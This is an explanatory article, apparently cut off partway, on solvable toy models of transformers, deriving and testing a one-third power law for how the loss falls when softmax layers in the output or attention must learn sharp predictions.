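# Solvable toy models of transformers: what they explain, what they predict and what compute they save

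## What a solvable model is and what it leaves out of a transformer

Transformers are the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A solvable toy model of a transformer is a neural network that keeps only one or two of the transformer's parts, so that researchers can use equations to work out its trained state or the course of its training. They use these toy models to explain what happens inside large models, predict how training them will go, and reduce the compute that training takes.

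Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, data and training rule, and they can record every weight at every step of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks are still hard to understand because these ingredients interact in nonlinear ways across billions of weights. The paper compares solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems that gave physicists intuition for much broader classes of system. How well the comparison holds depends on what a model leaves out to be solvable.

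### The parts of a transformer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so each token's final vector is its original embedding plus the updates from all the layers.

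A layer has two kinds of component. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, a head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. From the vector h at each position it computes a query q = W_Q h, a key k = W_K h and a value v = W_V h. The attention that position i pays to position j is

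a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the positions that i may read (in a language model, itself and the earlier ones). The head then adds W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j to the vector at position i. Queries and keys settle where the head reads; values settle what it copies.

After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix to produce one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Every attention head also uses softmax.

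Softmax depends on the differences between logits, and it exaggerates them. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C.

| Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities | Loss if A comes next | Loss if B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Doubling the logits keeps their order but squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so the distribution becomes more peaked. The standard deviation of the logits measures how peaked it is. Physicists call this inverse temperature, and a shorter name is "coldness". It is 0.82 in the top row, 1.63 in the middle row and 3.27 in the bottom row.

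The loss in the table is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers its average over a large body of text. A prediction that puts most of its probability on one token gives a small loss if that token comes next and a large one if it doesn't. Since nobody can predict text perfectly, the average loss has a floor above zero, and the part above the floor is called the reducible loss. Theorists often work with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus this floor. Training is the same with either, because they differ only by a constant.

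Gradient descent lowers the loss L by changing the weights θ to θ − η∇L at each step, where ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the true ones, so the corrections shrink as the prediction improves. Most theory replaces the steps with gradient flow, the smooth motion in the limit of infinitely small steps. The natural measure of time for this motion is the dynamic time τ, the sum of the learning rates so far.

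### What the usual reductions discard

Nobody can solve these equations for a full transformer. Solvable models combine several reductions, and each has a price.

Reducing a transformer to one layer removes composition, in which a later layer uses what an earlier one computed. One mechanism this affects is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts B. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do this only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that suffices. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough even when the next token depends on any fixed number of preceding tokens. Even a fully solved one-layer model of reasonable size therefore cannot explain induction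 heads.

Many solvable models have no MLPs either. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) leaves them out to study attention alone, and calls the omission "a very dramatic simplification" and a major weakness of the work.

Removing the softmax from attention simplifies the model further. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) does this and also merges W_Q with W_K into one matrix and W_V with W_O into another, so the head's output is a sum of products of its inputs. Theorists can average such products exactly. But the attention weights in this "linear attention" no longer add up to one and may be negative. Doubling the scores also doubles the output, whereas with softmax it would shift more weight to the highest-scoring tokens.

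How much softmax matters depends on the task. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences of random tokens in which the correct answer depends on a single token at a random position. The head can recognise that token only by learning a hidden direction. With unlimited data, a softmax head reaches the lowest error possible for any method, but a linear head does not. The paper connects this result to an earlier comparison of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, in which alternatives to softmax attention did about as well on tests of linguistic skill but worse at retrieving facts from long texts. Those alternatives were not the linear heads of the theory, so the parallel is only suggestive.

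Solvable models also need inputs with simple statistics, so researchers usually draw every token vector at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Any weighted sum of these numbers is also Gaussian, so a mean and a variance fully describe what a weight vector can extract from the input. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) describes its inputs as sentences of uncorrelated words, which have no grammar, no topic and no difference between common and rare words. Such inputs leave out the mechanism behind theories that attribute the slow fall of the loss to the uneven frequencies of things to be learned in text. This omission can also be useful, because if a toy model shows the same slow fall without uneven frequencies, they cannot be the only possible cause.

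In a teacher-student setup, a fixed model called the teacher provides the correct answers for random inputs, and a second model, the student, learns to match them. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup for the output layer alone. The teacher is a fixed random matrix W_T. Given a random vector x, it produces the probabilities softmax(W_T x), and a scale factor on W_T sets how peaked they are. The student is a second matrix of the same shape, W_S, which gradient descent adjusts until softmax(W_S x) matches the teacher's output. In one experiment, x had 32 entries and there were 128 possible outputs. A perfect solution exists and the researcher knows it, so they can measure how far the student is from it and in which respect. Text has no such teacher, so the theory leaves out any error that comes from a mismatch between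 a real model's architecture and language.

The last common reduction is to let the model become infinitely large. Random fluctuations then average out and only bulk quantities remain, as in the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still describes a real volume of gas. The result depends on how one takes the limit. Simon and colleagues explain that if the final layer's weights shrink as one over the square root of the network's width, each weight moves so little during training that the network never changes its internal representation of the data. Theorists call this the lazy regime. If the weights shrink as one over the width, the representation does change. A theory of the lazy regime therefore can't explain how a network learns features, even if the theory is exact.

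Attention models involve a similar choice. Cui and colleagues let the length of the token vectors and the number of training examples grow in proportion, while the rank of the query and key weights stays small. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, by Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), lets the width of a head grow with the length of the token vectors, which is closer to practice, and the number of examples grow as the square of that length. Both analyses keep the number of tokens fixed, so neither is very informative about very long contexts.

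### Three meanings of "solved"

Papers use the word "solved" for results of quite different strength.

In the strictest case, a solvable model has a closed formula for its trained weights. Zhang and colleagues trained their linear head on prompts that each contain N examples of a random linear rule, followed by a query. They proved that gradient flow, from a suitable starting point, converges to a specific pair of matrices. For inputs of dimension d with equal spread in all directions, the trained head multiplies each example's input by its label, averages the results, takes the product with the query, and divides by 1 + (d + 1)/N. With d = 20 and N = 40, the divisor is 1.525. Anyone can check such a formula against a simulation and see its weak points. The correction for the spread of the inputs is fixed once training ends, so the head fails when a new prompt has inputs with a different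 spread. The larger softmax transformers that Zhang and colleagues also trained did better on such prompts, so even an exact result may not carry over to real models.

More often, "solved" means that a handful of numbers obey exact equations in the limit of infinite size. Take a student with a single weight vector k, with D entries, that has to find a hidden direction k_T. On a Gaussian input x, the student's output depends on x only through x · k, and the right answer only through x · k_T. These two quantities are jointly Gaussian, so the average loss depends only on the length of k, the length of k_T and the overlap k · k_T, whatever the value of D. These summary quantities are called order parameters, a term from statistical physics. Duranthon and colleagues reduce the error of their attention head, which has two weight vectors, to a function of at most seven numbers. *Specialization of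 softmax attention heads* (2026) does the same for several heads at once, writing each head's weights as its overlaps with the hidden directions plus a remainder.

The equations for order parameters seldom have a closed-form solution. In the model of Cui and colleagues, each quantity appears in the equations for the others, so a computer has to solve them together numerically. The solution describes the best weights for a given amount of data, but not how training reaches them. The derivation is not always a proof, either. Boncoraglio and colleagues obtained their main result with the replica method, a physics technique that is usually reliable but not rigorous, and they expect that a rigorous treatment is possible.

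The path a model takes during training is harder to calculate than the lowest loss it can reach. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) shows that finding the lowest loss over huge attention matrices reduces to a search over finitely many order parameters. The training dynamics reduce in the same way if gradient descent acts directly on the combined query-key matrix. But transformers train the query and key matrices separately, and the equations for that case keep introducing quantities outside the original set.

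In the loosest sense of "solved", the solution starts from a guess. Liu and colleagues could not solve the equation for their student matrix, so they watched it train and noticed that it soon pointed in the same direction as the teacher and then mainly grew. They assumed that the student is always a multiple of the teacher, which leaves one variable, the student's coldness. They expanded the loss for large coldness, obtained a power law in training time, and checked it in simulations, where it held for students that start small. When they added weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights from growing, the loss still followed the predicted law in some runs while the coldness did not. With this method, the conclusion can be right even when the assumption is wrong, so agreement on the loss alone does not establish the mechanism.

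### What would count as success

Explaining, predicting and saving compute are separate claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

A solved mechanism explains a large model only if it appears in that model and passes tests that intervene on it. Barez and colleagues describe the two usual tests, in which researchers disable the mechanism's components to see whether the behaviour suffers (necessity), then disable everything else to see whether the behaviour remains (sufficiency). Few proposed mechanisms pass both cleanly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a mechanism typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cautions that internal activity that predicts a model's refusals is only correlated with them. If changing that activity changes how often the model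 refuses, this shows an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the activity is *the* refusal mechanism. By the same reasoning, a pattern of weights in a large model that resembles a toy solution is only correlational evidence until someone intervenes on it.

A prediction has to come before the measurement. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle-physics data, fitted a formula for the loss to runs that each used less than 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, then forecast the loss of five models trained afterwards. The largest error was 0.66%. Such forecasts have a limited range. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts of the test performance of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, were useful only when they were based on models whose training compute was within about a factor of 100 of its own.

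Both of these studies fitted curves to data, and a solved model should offer something that a fitted curve does not. As training time or model size x grows, the loss often falls toward a floor, with the gap above the floor following a power law, c/x^a. The exponent a sets how fast the gap shrinks, and the coefficient c sets its scale. If a = 1/2, halving the gap takes four times as much x. A theory that derives a without fitting it makes a real prediction, but forecasting an actual loss also requires c and the floor.

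Claims that a method saves training compute need the most scrutiny. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers with AdamW, long the standard for language models. Earlier papers had reported that such alternatives train 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but much of the gain came from poorly tuned baselines. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a model of 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. Rankings could also change late in training, as the learning rate fell. A saving derived from a toy model therefore has to hold against a tuned baseline, at several model sizes and at the end of training. A saving seen only at 100 million parameters is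 weak evidence about how much compute a large model would save.

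## The output softmax: why sharp predictions are learned slowly

Liu and colleagues solved a simplified version of a language model's output layer on its own, using the teacher-student setup described above, with a student matrix W_S and a fixed teacher matrix W_T. They found that when the teacher's distributions are peaked, the loss falls as the inverse cube root of the dynamic time τ. This happens even though the inputs lack the uneven frequencies that most earlier theories use to explain why the loss falls slowly.

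### Reducing the student to one number

Let the Gaussian input x have m entries, and let there be n classes to choose from. The teacher's matrix is W_T = β* Ŵ/√m, where every entry of Ŵ is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. The product Ŵx/√m gives each class a score, and the scores have a standard deviation of about one. Multiplying them by β* turns them into logits, so β* is the teacher's coldness. Under gradient flow the student's matrix changes at the rate

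dW_S/dτ = ⟨(p − q) xᵀ⟩,

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's, and the brackets for an average over inputs. This equation has no known general solution, because q depends on W_S through the softmax.

The aligned-student assumption gets around the difficulty. It sets W_S = β Ŵ/√m, with the same Ŵ as in the teacher. The student then ranks the classes exactly as the teacher does on every input, and differs only in how much probability it puts on the top ones. With the 32 inputs and 128 classes of their experiments, the assumption replaces 4,096 weights with the single number β, the student's coldness, which obeys

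dβ/dτ = −(1/n) dL/dβ.

This equation is for plain gradient descent. For Adam, from which AdamW derives, Liu and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by an unknown constant. They have no derivation for this step and rely on its agreement with experiment.

There are reasons to think that a student aligns first and grows afterwards. A given update turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one, so weights that start small can turn towards the teacher early on. For two classes, *Directional Convergence Analysis under Spherically Symmetric Distribution* (Lin and Zhang, 2021) proves this for a single weight vector w that learns which side of a plane an input lies on, with exact gradients and inputs spread equally in all directions. If θ is the angle between w and the correct direction, the time taken to reach 1 − cos θ ≤ ε grows only as the square of ln(1/ε). The length of w grows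 without limit, but far more slowly than the angle shrinks.

### From near-ties to the one-third law

The case of two classes contains the whole argument. Suppose the teacher is so cold that it puts practically all its probability on the class with the higher score, and let g be the gap between the two scores. The student's logits differ by βg, so it gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), and its loss on this input is

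ln(1 + e^(−βg)).

At a student coldness of β = 10, the loss is 0.00005 on an input with a gap of 1, 0.31 with a gap of 0.1, and 0.64 with a gap of 0.01, which is close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. If β rises to 100, the loss drops to almost zero for the gap of 0.1 and to 0.31 for the gap of 0.01. Nearly all the remaining loss therefore comes from near-ties, and the gap that counts as a near-tie shrinks as 1/β.

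To get the average loss, weight each gap by its probability density ρ(g). For large β only gaps up to a few times 1/β contribute, and over such a short range ρ(g) hardly differs from ρ(0). Writing u for βg gives

L ≈ (ρ(0)/β) ∫₀^∞ ln(1 + e^(−u)) du = A/β, with A = π²ρ(0)/12.

The loss is inversely proportional to the student's coldness, provided that ρ(0) is not zero.

The slope of this loss is −dL/dβ = A/β². One factor of 1/β is there because fewer inputs remain undecided as β grows. The other is there because the undecided inputs have small gaps, so a change in β hardly moves their logits apart. Putting the slope into the equation for β gives

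dβ/dτ = A/(nβ²), so β³ = 3Aτ/n plus a constant.

At late times β grows as τ^(1/3), and the loss, A/β, falls as τ^(−1/3).

Halving the loss therefore takes 2³ = 8 times the dynamic time. At a constant learning rate, a student that has trained for 1,000 steps needs 8,000 steps in total to halve its loss, 64,000 to quarter it and a million to cut it to a tenth. The exponent requires no fitting, but the coefficient, A^(2/3)(n/3)^(1/3), does because A depends on how common near-ties are. Halving the density of near-ties multiplies the loss by 0.63 and does not change the exponent.

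For more than two classes, Liu and colleagues borrow a method from statistical physics. Softmax has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability that a physical system is in each of its possible states, and β takes the place of the inverse temperature. The central quantity is the average of ln Z, where Z = Σ exp(βs_i) is the sum in the denominator of the softmax and s_i is the score of class i. The low-temperature expansion writes this average, for large β, as

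⟨ln Z⟩ = c₀β + c₁ + c₂/β + …

Here c₀ is the average top score, roughly √(2 ln n) for Gaussian scores. The term c₁ vanishes unless exact ties have a positive probability. The term c₂ comes from near-ties and does the work of A in the two-class case. If both student and teacher are cold, the terms of the loss combine into

L ≈ (c₂/β)(1 − β/β*)².

The last factor limits how long the law lasts. At a tenth of the teacher's coldness, the student's loss is already 19% below the pure law c₂/β, and at half the teacher's coldness it is 75% below. There is also a lower limit, because the expansion is valid only when β is larger than about √(2 ln n), which is 3.1 for 128 classes. The one-third law holds between these limits.

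Liu and colleagues illustrate near-ties in language with the words "my favorite pet is a", after which "dog" and "cat" may be equally likely. But if the teacher gives both words equal probability, a student that does the same incurs no loss, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. The loss comes from inputs with a gap well above 1/β* but not much above 1/β, where the teacher's prediction is sharp and the student's isn't yet.

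### What the simulations found

Liu and colleagues first checked the expansion without training anything. They built aligned students with many different coldnesses, sampled their inputs, and measured the loss and its slope. For a teacher with a coldness of 100, the loss fell as β^(−1.15) and the slope as β^(−2.26), while the theoretical powers are −1 and −2. These differences exceed the fitting errors (0.04 and 0.01), but they are in the expected direction because the factor (1 − β/β*)² steepens both curves. The fitted values also moved towards −1 and −2 for colder teachers. The differences largely cancel in the time law. A slope of β^(−2.26) makes β grow as τ^(1/3.26), so the loss falls as τ^(−0.35), close to the theoretical τ^(−1/3).

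They then ran the training, using batches of 1,024 examples and starting all weights at zero. They tested eight teachers with coldness between 0.58 and 577. For the two flattest teachers, with coldness below 3.1, the loss fell exponentially. As the teachers got colder, the loss curves approached a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope near −1/3. With the coldest teacher and the best learning rate, the student's coldness grew as τ^0.38, a little faster than the predicted τ^0.33.

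The learning rate matters mainly through τ. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates the gradient from a random batch at each step), every learning rate from 0.01 to 10 gave the same curve of loss against dynamic time. With Adam this held only up to a threshold, above which the loss became noisy and stopped falling while the student's coldness overshot the prediction. This suggests that the weights were growing without turning towards the teacher. The best learning rate was roughly the largest one for which the loss still followed the common curve. A schedule that raised the learning rate briefly and then lowered it along a cosine also gave the one-third law when the loss was plotted against τ. By the end of those runs the student nearly matched the teacher, and the loss dropped sharply below the power law.

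When the initial weights are large, the loss takes longer to start following the law. Liu and colleagues gave some students random initial weights as large as the teacher's. These weights pointed in the wrong direction, so the students made sharp, wrong predictions. Their loss fell quickly while the weights shrank and turned, then followed the same slow curve as the other students' loss. In Lin and Zhang's proof, a badly aligned weight vector likewise first gets shorter and later grows without limit.

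The one-number theory can't explain the results with weight decay. In the runs mentioned in the previous section, the student's coldness barely rose, so the improvement must have come from rotation of the weights. Growth of the logits is therefore sufficient to produce the exponent in this model, but not necessary. Liu and colleagues suggest that loss and gradient vanish as power laws in every direction of the weights, including those that rotate the student, but they don't derive this.

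The best evidence that the softmax is responsible comes from removing it. When Liu and colleagues trained the same matrix to match the teacher's logits directly, using squared error, the loss fell exponentially if the inputs were evenly spread. It followed a power law only when they gave the inputs an uneven, power-law spread over directions, and the exponent depended on that spread. With the softmax in place, the same uneven inputs changed the coefficient but left the exponent at 1/3. Exponents near 1/3 also appeared in some other architectures. For a student with six extra layers, learning from a teacher with 128, the exponent approached 1/3 as the teacher's temperature was lowered, and a small network classifying handwritten digits gave 0.35.

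### When the exponent is not one third

Liu and colleagues call the exponent "universal" in the physicists' sense, meaning that it stays the same when many details of the system change, provided a few generic conditions hold. Changing those conditions shows how much the exponent depends on each.

With a flat target, the loss falls exponentially rather than as a power law. When the student's coldness β and the teacher's coldness β* are both small, the loss is ½(β* − β)². With 128 classes and plain gradient descent, it halves about every 44 units of dynamic time. The loss is also quadratic in β* − β when the student is close to a cold teacher, so the final approach is again exponential, but its rate is proportional to 1/β*³. The time needed to get that close also grows as β*³, so a teacher twice as cold keeps the student in the slow regime about eight times as long.

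The exponent also depends on the density of near-ties. *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (Sclocchi and Wyart, 2023) solves a related two-class model trained on the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is correct by a set margin. In this model, the density of inputs at a small distance d from the boundary between the classes is proportional to d^χ. When the noise of SGD dominates, the error falls as t^(−(1+χ)/(3+χ)), where t is the training time. For Gaussian inputs χ is zero, and the exponent is 1/3. If inputs thin out near the boundary, χ is positive and the error falls faster; with χ = 1 the exponent is 1/2. Repeating the softmax derivation with a density proportional to g^χ gives the same formula for the loss. Sclocchi and Wyart cite estimates of χ above zero for image datasets, so the exponent in real data may not be exactly 1/3.

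In the extreme case there are no near-ties at all. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, analysed softmax classification of inputs that form one tight, well-separated cluster per class. Once the student has learned every class, the loss falls as 1/t. (If some classes are much rarer than others, an earlier phase follows a different power law, which the class frequencies set.)

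| Target and data | Late loss | Dynamic time needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked, near-ties of every size | τ^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| Peaked, density of gaps proportional to g | τ^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Peaked, no gaps below some minimum | τ^(−1) | Twice as much |
| Flat | Exponential | A fixed extra amount |

All four cases use the same output layer, softmax and loss. A softmax that has to become sharp makes training slow when the data contain near-ties of every size.

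### A solution with rotation and noise

An aligned student has the same top class as its teacher on every input, so its error rate is zero from the start. The theory of Liu and colleagues therefore describes how a student becomes confident, but not how it stops making mistakes. In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) solved a version that covers both.

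Their teacher has K classes with mutually perpendicular weight vectors, and it reveals only the top class for each input. Such hard labels are the limit of an infinitely cold teacher. The student takes one SGD step for each batch of b new examples, so its gradients are noisy, and it may start out pointing in any direction. Kühn and colleagues let the number of inputs N go to infinity and assume that all classes are statistically interchangeable. Two order parameters then describe the student completely. The overlap D measures how much of the teacher the student has absorbed, and it takes the place of β. The residual variance Δ measures the random part of the student's weights, which has nothing to do with the teacher. Apart from a shift common to all classes, which softmax ignores, the student's logit for class a is

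D u_a + √Δ z_a,

where u_a is the teacher's score and z_a is an independent standard Gaussian. The aligned student is the special case Δ = 0.

Kühn and colleagues show that, from any starting point, Δ stays bounded while D grows without limit, as long as the learning rates are bounded and their sum diverges. The student therefore ends up pointing in the teacher's direction, in the sense that the random part becomes ever smaller relative to the rest. For this setting, they derive what Liu and colleagues assumed.

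Once D is large, student and teacher agree almost perfectly except in thin layers around the decision boundaries, the places where the teacher's two highest scores tie. Each layer contains the inputs with a gap of up to about 1/D. Inputs outside the layers contribute exponentially little to training. Inside a layer only two classes compete, so the two-class calculation applies again, now with noise. With t for the number of steps divided by N, and η for the learning rate, the result is

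dD/dt = (K c_K η / 2D²)(π²/6 + Δ),

dΔ/dt = (K c_K / D)(η² B(Δ)/b − 2ηΔ).

The constant c_K is the density of ties between a given pair of classes at the top of the ranking (0.141 for three classes), and B(Δ) is a slowly growing function that starts at 0.386. The equation for D has the same 1/D² as before, so D grows as t^(1/3). In the equation for Δ, each step adds noise in proportion to η²/b, and the gradient removes it in proportion to ηΔ. At a fixed learning rate, these effects balance and Δ settles at a noise floor of about 0.19 η/b when η/b is small.

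The loss and the error rate depend on D and Δ in different ways:

loss ≈ ½ K(K − 1) c_K (π²/6 + Δ)/D,

error ≈ K(K − 1) c_K √Δ/(√π D).

With Δ at its floor, the error rate and the loss both fall as t^(−1/3). For three classes, a learning rate of 1 and a batch size of one, the formulas give an error rate of 2.3% and a loss of 0.075 at t = 1,000, and half of each at t = 8,000. For a student with 500 inputs, these times correspond to 500,000 and 4 million steps.

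The error and the loss have the same exponent for different reasons. A student makes a mistake when its random part outweighs a small gap, so the error measures the angle between student and teacher. The loss is positive even at zero angle, because the student still assigns some probability to the wrong answer in near-ties that it gets right. Without gradient noise, Δ would go to zero and the error would fall faster than any power of t, while the loss would still follow its one-third law. Larger batches have a similar but milder effect, lowering the error roughly as 1/√b and hardly changing the loss at a given number of steps.

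### Lowering the learning rate

The noise floor is proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the learning rate during training reduces mistakes, but it also slows the growth of D. Suppose η falls as t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. The dynamic time grows only as t^(1−γ), so D grows as t^((1−γ)/3) and the loss falls as t^(−(1−γ)/3). The loss law is the same as before when measured in dynamic time. Δ shrinks along with η, as t^(−γ). The error is proportional to √Δ/D, so it falls as t^(−(2+γ)/6).

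| γ | Loss exponent | Steps to halve the loss | Error exponent | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 8 times as many | 1/3 | 8 times as many |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 16 times | 3/8 | 6.3 times |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 64 times | 5/12 | 5.3 times |
| 3/4 | 1/12 | 4,096 times | 11/24 | 4.5 times |

The error exponent rises towards 1/2 as γ approaches 1, but a schedule with γ = 1 does not reach 1/2. At γ = 1, the learning rate falls too fast for the gradient to remove the old noise, and the error eventually falls more slowly than any power of t. This slowdown takes a very long time to appear, and in simulations with γ = 1 the exponent stayed close to 1/2 over the whole range that Kühn and colleagues tested. If γ is above 1, the learning rates add up to a finite total, and both loss and error stall above zero.

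In this model, the schedule that is best for accuracy is bad for the loss. Removing all the noise would eliminate the errors but lower the loss only a little, because noise accounts for little of the loss. At a learning rate of 1 and a batch size of one, Δ is about 0.25, compared with the π²/6 = 1.64 that comes from undecided near-ties, so removing the noise would lower the loss by about 13%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the reduction would be about 1%.

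Physicists found the same exponent decades ago in the perceptron rule, which is simpler, has no softmax and changes the weights only after a mistake. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, a review by Mace and Coolen from the late 1990s, reports that the perceptron's error falls as t^(−1/3) at a constant learning rate and as 1/t under the best possible schedule. Because the two-class version of the task allows this faster learning, the limit of 1/2 is specific to softmax training with power-law schedules. Kühn and colleagues also obtained the one-third law for a two-class student with a smooth, saturating output and squared error in place of softmax and cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues' explanation, that softmax and cross-entropy cause the law, now looks too narrow.

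### How far the solution reaches

In simulations of the model with three classes and 500 inputs, Kühn and colleagues found that both the exponents and the coefficients closely matched the equations. Between t = 100 and t = 100,000, the median gap among errors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/D, as expected if the errors lie in thin layers.

The results are more mixed when the model's assumptions don't hold. Gaussian inputs with an uneven spread took longer to reach the one-third law and then followed it. So did features that a pretrained image model had extracted from small images of aeroplanes, cars and horses, after Kühn and colleagues had evened out the features' spread and labelled them using a teacher with known weights. With the dataset's own labels, the error levelled off before any clean power law appeared. Kühn and colleagues count hard, noise-free labels among their restrictive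 assumptions, because soft targets or label noise can hide the late regime. Text has plenty of both, as many contexts allow several next tokens. The error law is therefore harder to apply to language models than the loss law, which Liu and colleagues derived for soft targets.

The number of classes raises a different worry. The thin-layer picture applies once D exceeds about √(2 ln K), and Kühn and colleagues estimate that this happens at

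t ≈ 4K ln K / (3η(π²/6 + Δ)).

At a learning rate of 1 and a batch size of one, this is about 6 for five classes and 320 for a hundred, the smallest and largest class counts above three in their simulations. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would be about 380,000, and each unit of t is N steps. No language model trains for that long. This doesn't rule the mechanism out, because the estimate assumes plain SGD and equally common classes, and neither assumption holds for language models. Only measurements on real models can show whether they reach the slow regime. Those measurements also have to cover more than the output layer, because the same exponent can arise in any softmax that has to become sharp, including those inside attention heads, as Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) argue in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*.

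## Whether attention or the output layer slows large models down

A large language model has one softmax in its output layer and one in every attention head, often more than a thousand in all. If any softmax that has to become sharp can produce the one-third law, we can't tell from a loss curve with that exponent which softmax is slow. In February 2026 Liu and colleagues took the output layer to be the bottleneck, but in September Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore concluded that attention is more likely.

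### A toy model with two softmaxes

To study a softmax in the middle of a network, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore placed a "gate" in front of the output layer. The input x is a random Gaussian vector with 32 entries. Write x̄ for x after normalisation, which rescales a vector so that the root mean square of its entries is one. The model computes

a = softmax(K x̄),

h = x̄ + Σ_k a_k V_k x̄,

q = softmax(W Norm(h)).

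The key matrix K produces eight scores, and the gate's softmax turns them into weights for eight value matrices, V_1 to V_8. The output matrix W then gives logits for 128 possible outcomes. Like an attention head, the gate uses a softmax to weight what is added to the vector. But its weights apply to the same eight matrices for every input, whereas a head's weights apply to the tokens of a text.

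The teacher has the same architecture as the student, but its weights are fixed. Because of the normalisation, each softmax's coldness depends only on the size of K or W, so the experimenters could set the teacher's gate coldness β_G* and output coldness β_H* separately. They tried eight values of each, from 1 to 1,000, and trained students on all 64 combinations with plain SGD for 10,000 steps. The corners of this grid give four regimes.

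| Teacher | Flat output | Peaked output |
|---|---|---|
| Flat gate | Loss eventually falls exponentially | Loss falls as τ^(−1/3) while W grows |
| Peaked gate | Loss falls as τ^(−1/3) while K grows | Loss falls as τ^(−1/3) while both grow |

Earlier results explain the top row. A softmax with small logits is nearly linear, so a model with two flat softmaxes behaves like a linear model and converges fast. A model with a flat gate and a peaked output reduces to the single output layer of the previous section.

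The result in the bottom left corner is new. The output layer there has an easy target, yet the loss falls as slowly as if the output had to be sharp. In runs with β_G* = 1,000 and a target output coldness of 1 or 2.7, the student's output coldness stopped rising at about the time the loss settled on the one-third slope, while the gate's coldness kept growing roughly as τ^(1/3). So the output layer had finished learning, and only the gate was still slowing the loss's decline. At a target output coldness of 7.2, above the rough threshold of 3.1 for 128 outcomes, the changeover was more gradual.

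The pattern held under several changes to the model and optimizer. Adam gave the same slopes less cleanly, and its runs became unstable late in training when both softmaxes were flat. The one-third law also held for gates built from a sigmoid or a hyperbolic tangent, which saturate as softmax does, and for a gate that was a real attention head over eight tokens.

### Why a softmax in the middle gives the same exponent

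Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore explain the bottom left corner by removing the parts that have stopped changing. Once W has converged, the loss is smallest when the student's vector h equals the teacher's h*, and near that point the loss is proportional to the square of the difference between them. They therefore discarded the output layer and trained the gate alone on the squared error between h and h*. The loss and the coldness followed the same one-third slopes. The value matrices stopped changing when this regime began, at a dynamic time of about 1,500, and only K changed after that.

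With the value matrices fixed, an error in h comes directly from an error in the gate's weights. The problem therefore reduces to a single matrix K that has to reproduce the teacher's gate probabilities under squared error. This is almost the problem of the previous section with a different loss. Take an aligned student with coldness β, a very cold teacher, and an input whose top two scores differ by g. The student gives the runner-up a probability of 1/(1 + e^(βg)) and gives the top option that much too little. Summing the two squared errors, averaging over gaps and dividing by the number of options d gives

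L ≈ (2 ln 2 − 1) ρ(0)/(dβ),

where ρ(0) is the density of near-ties, as before. The number 2 ln 2 − 1 is 0.386. With cross-entropy, the corresponding number was π²/12, or 0.822. The loss again falls as 1/β, and the rest of the derivation goes through unchanged.

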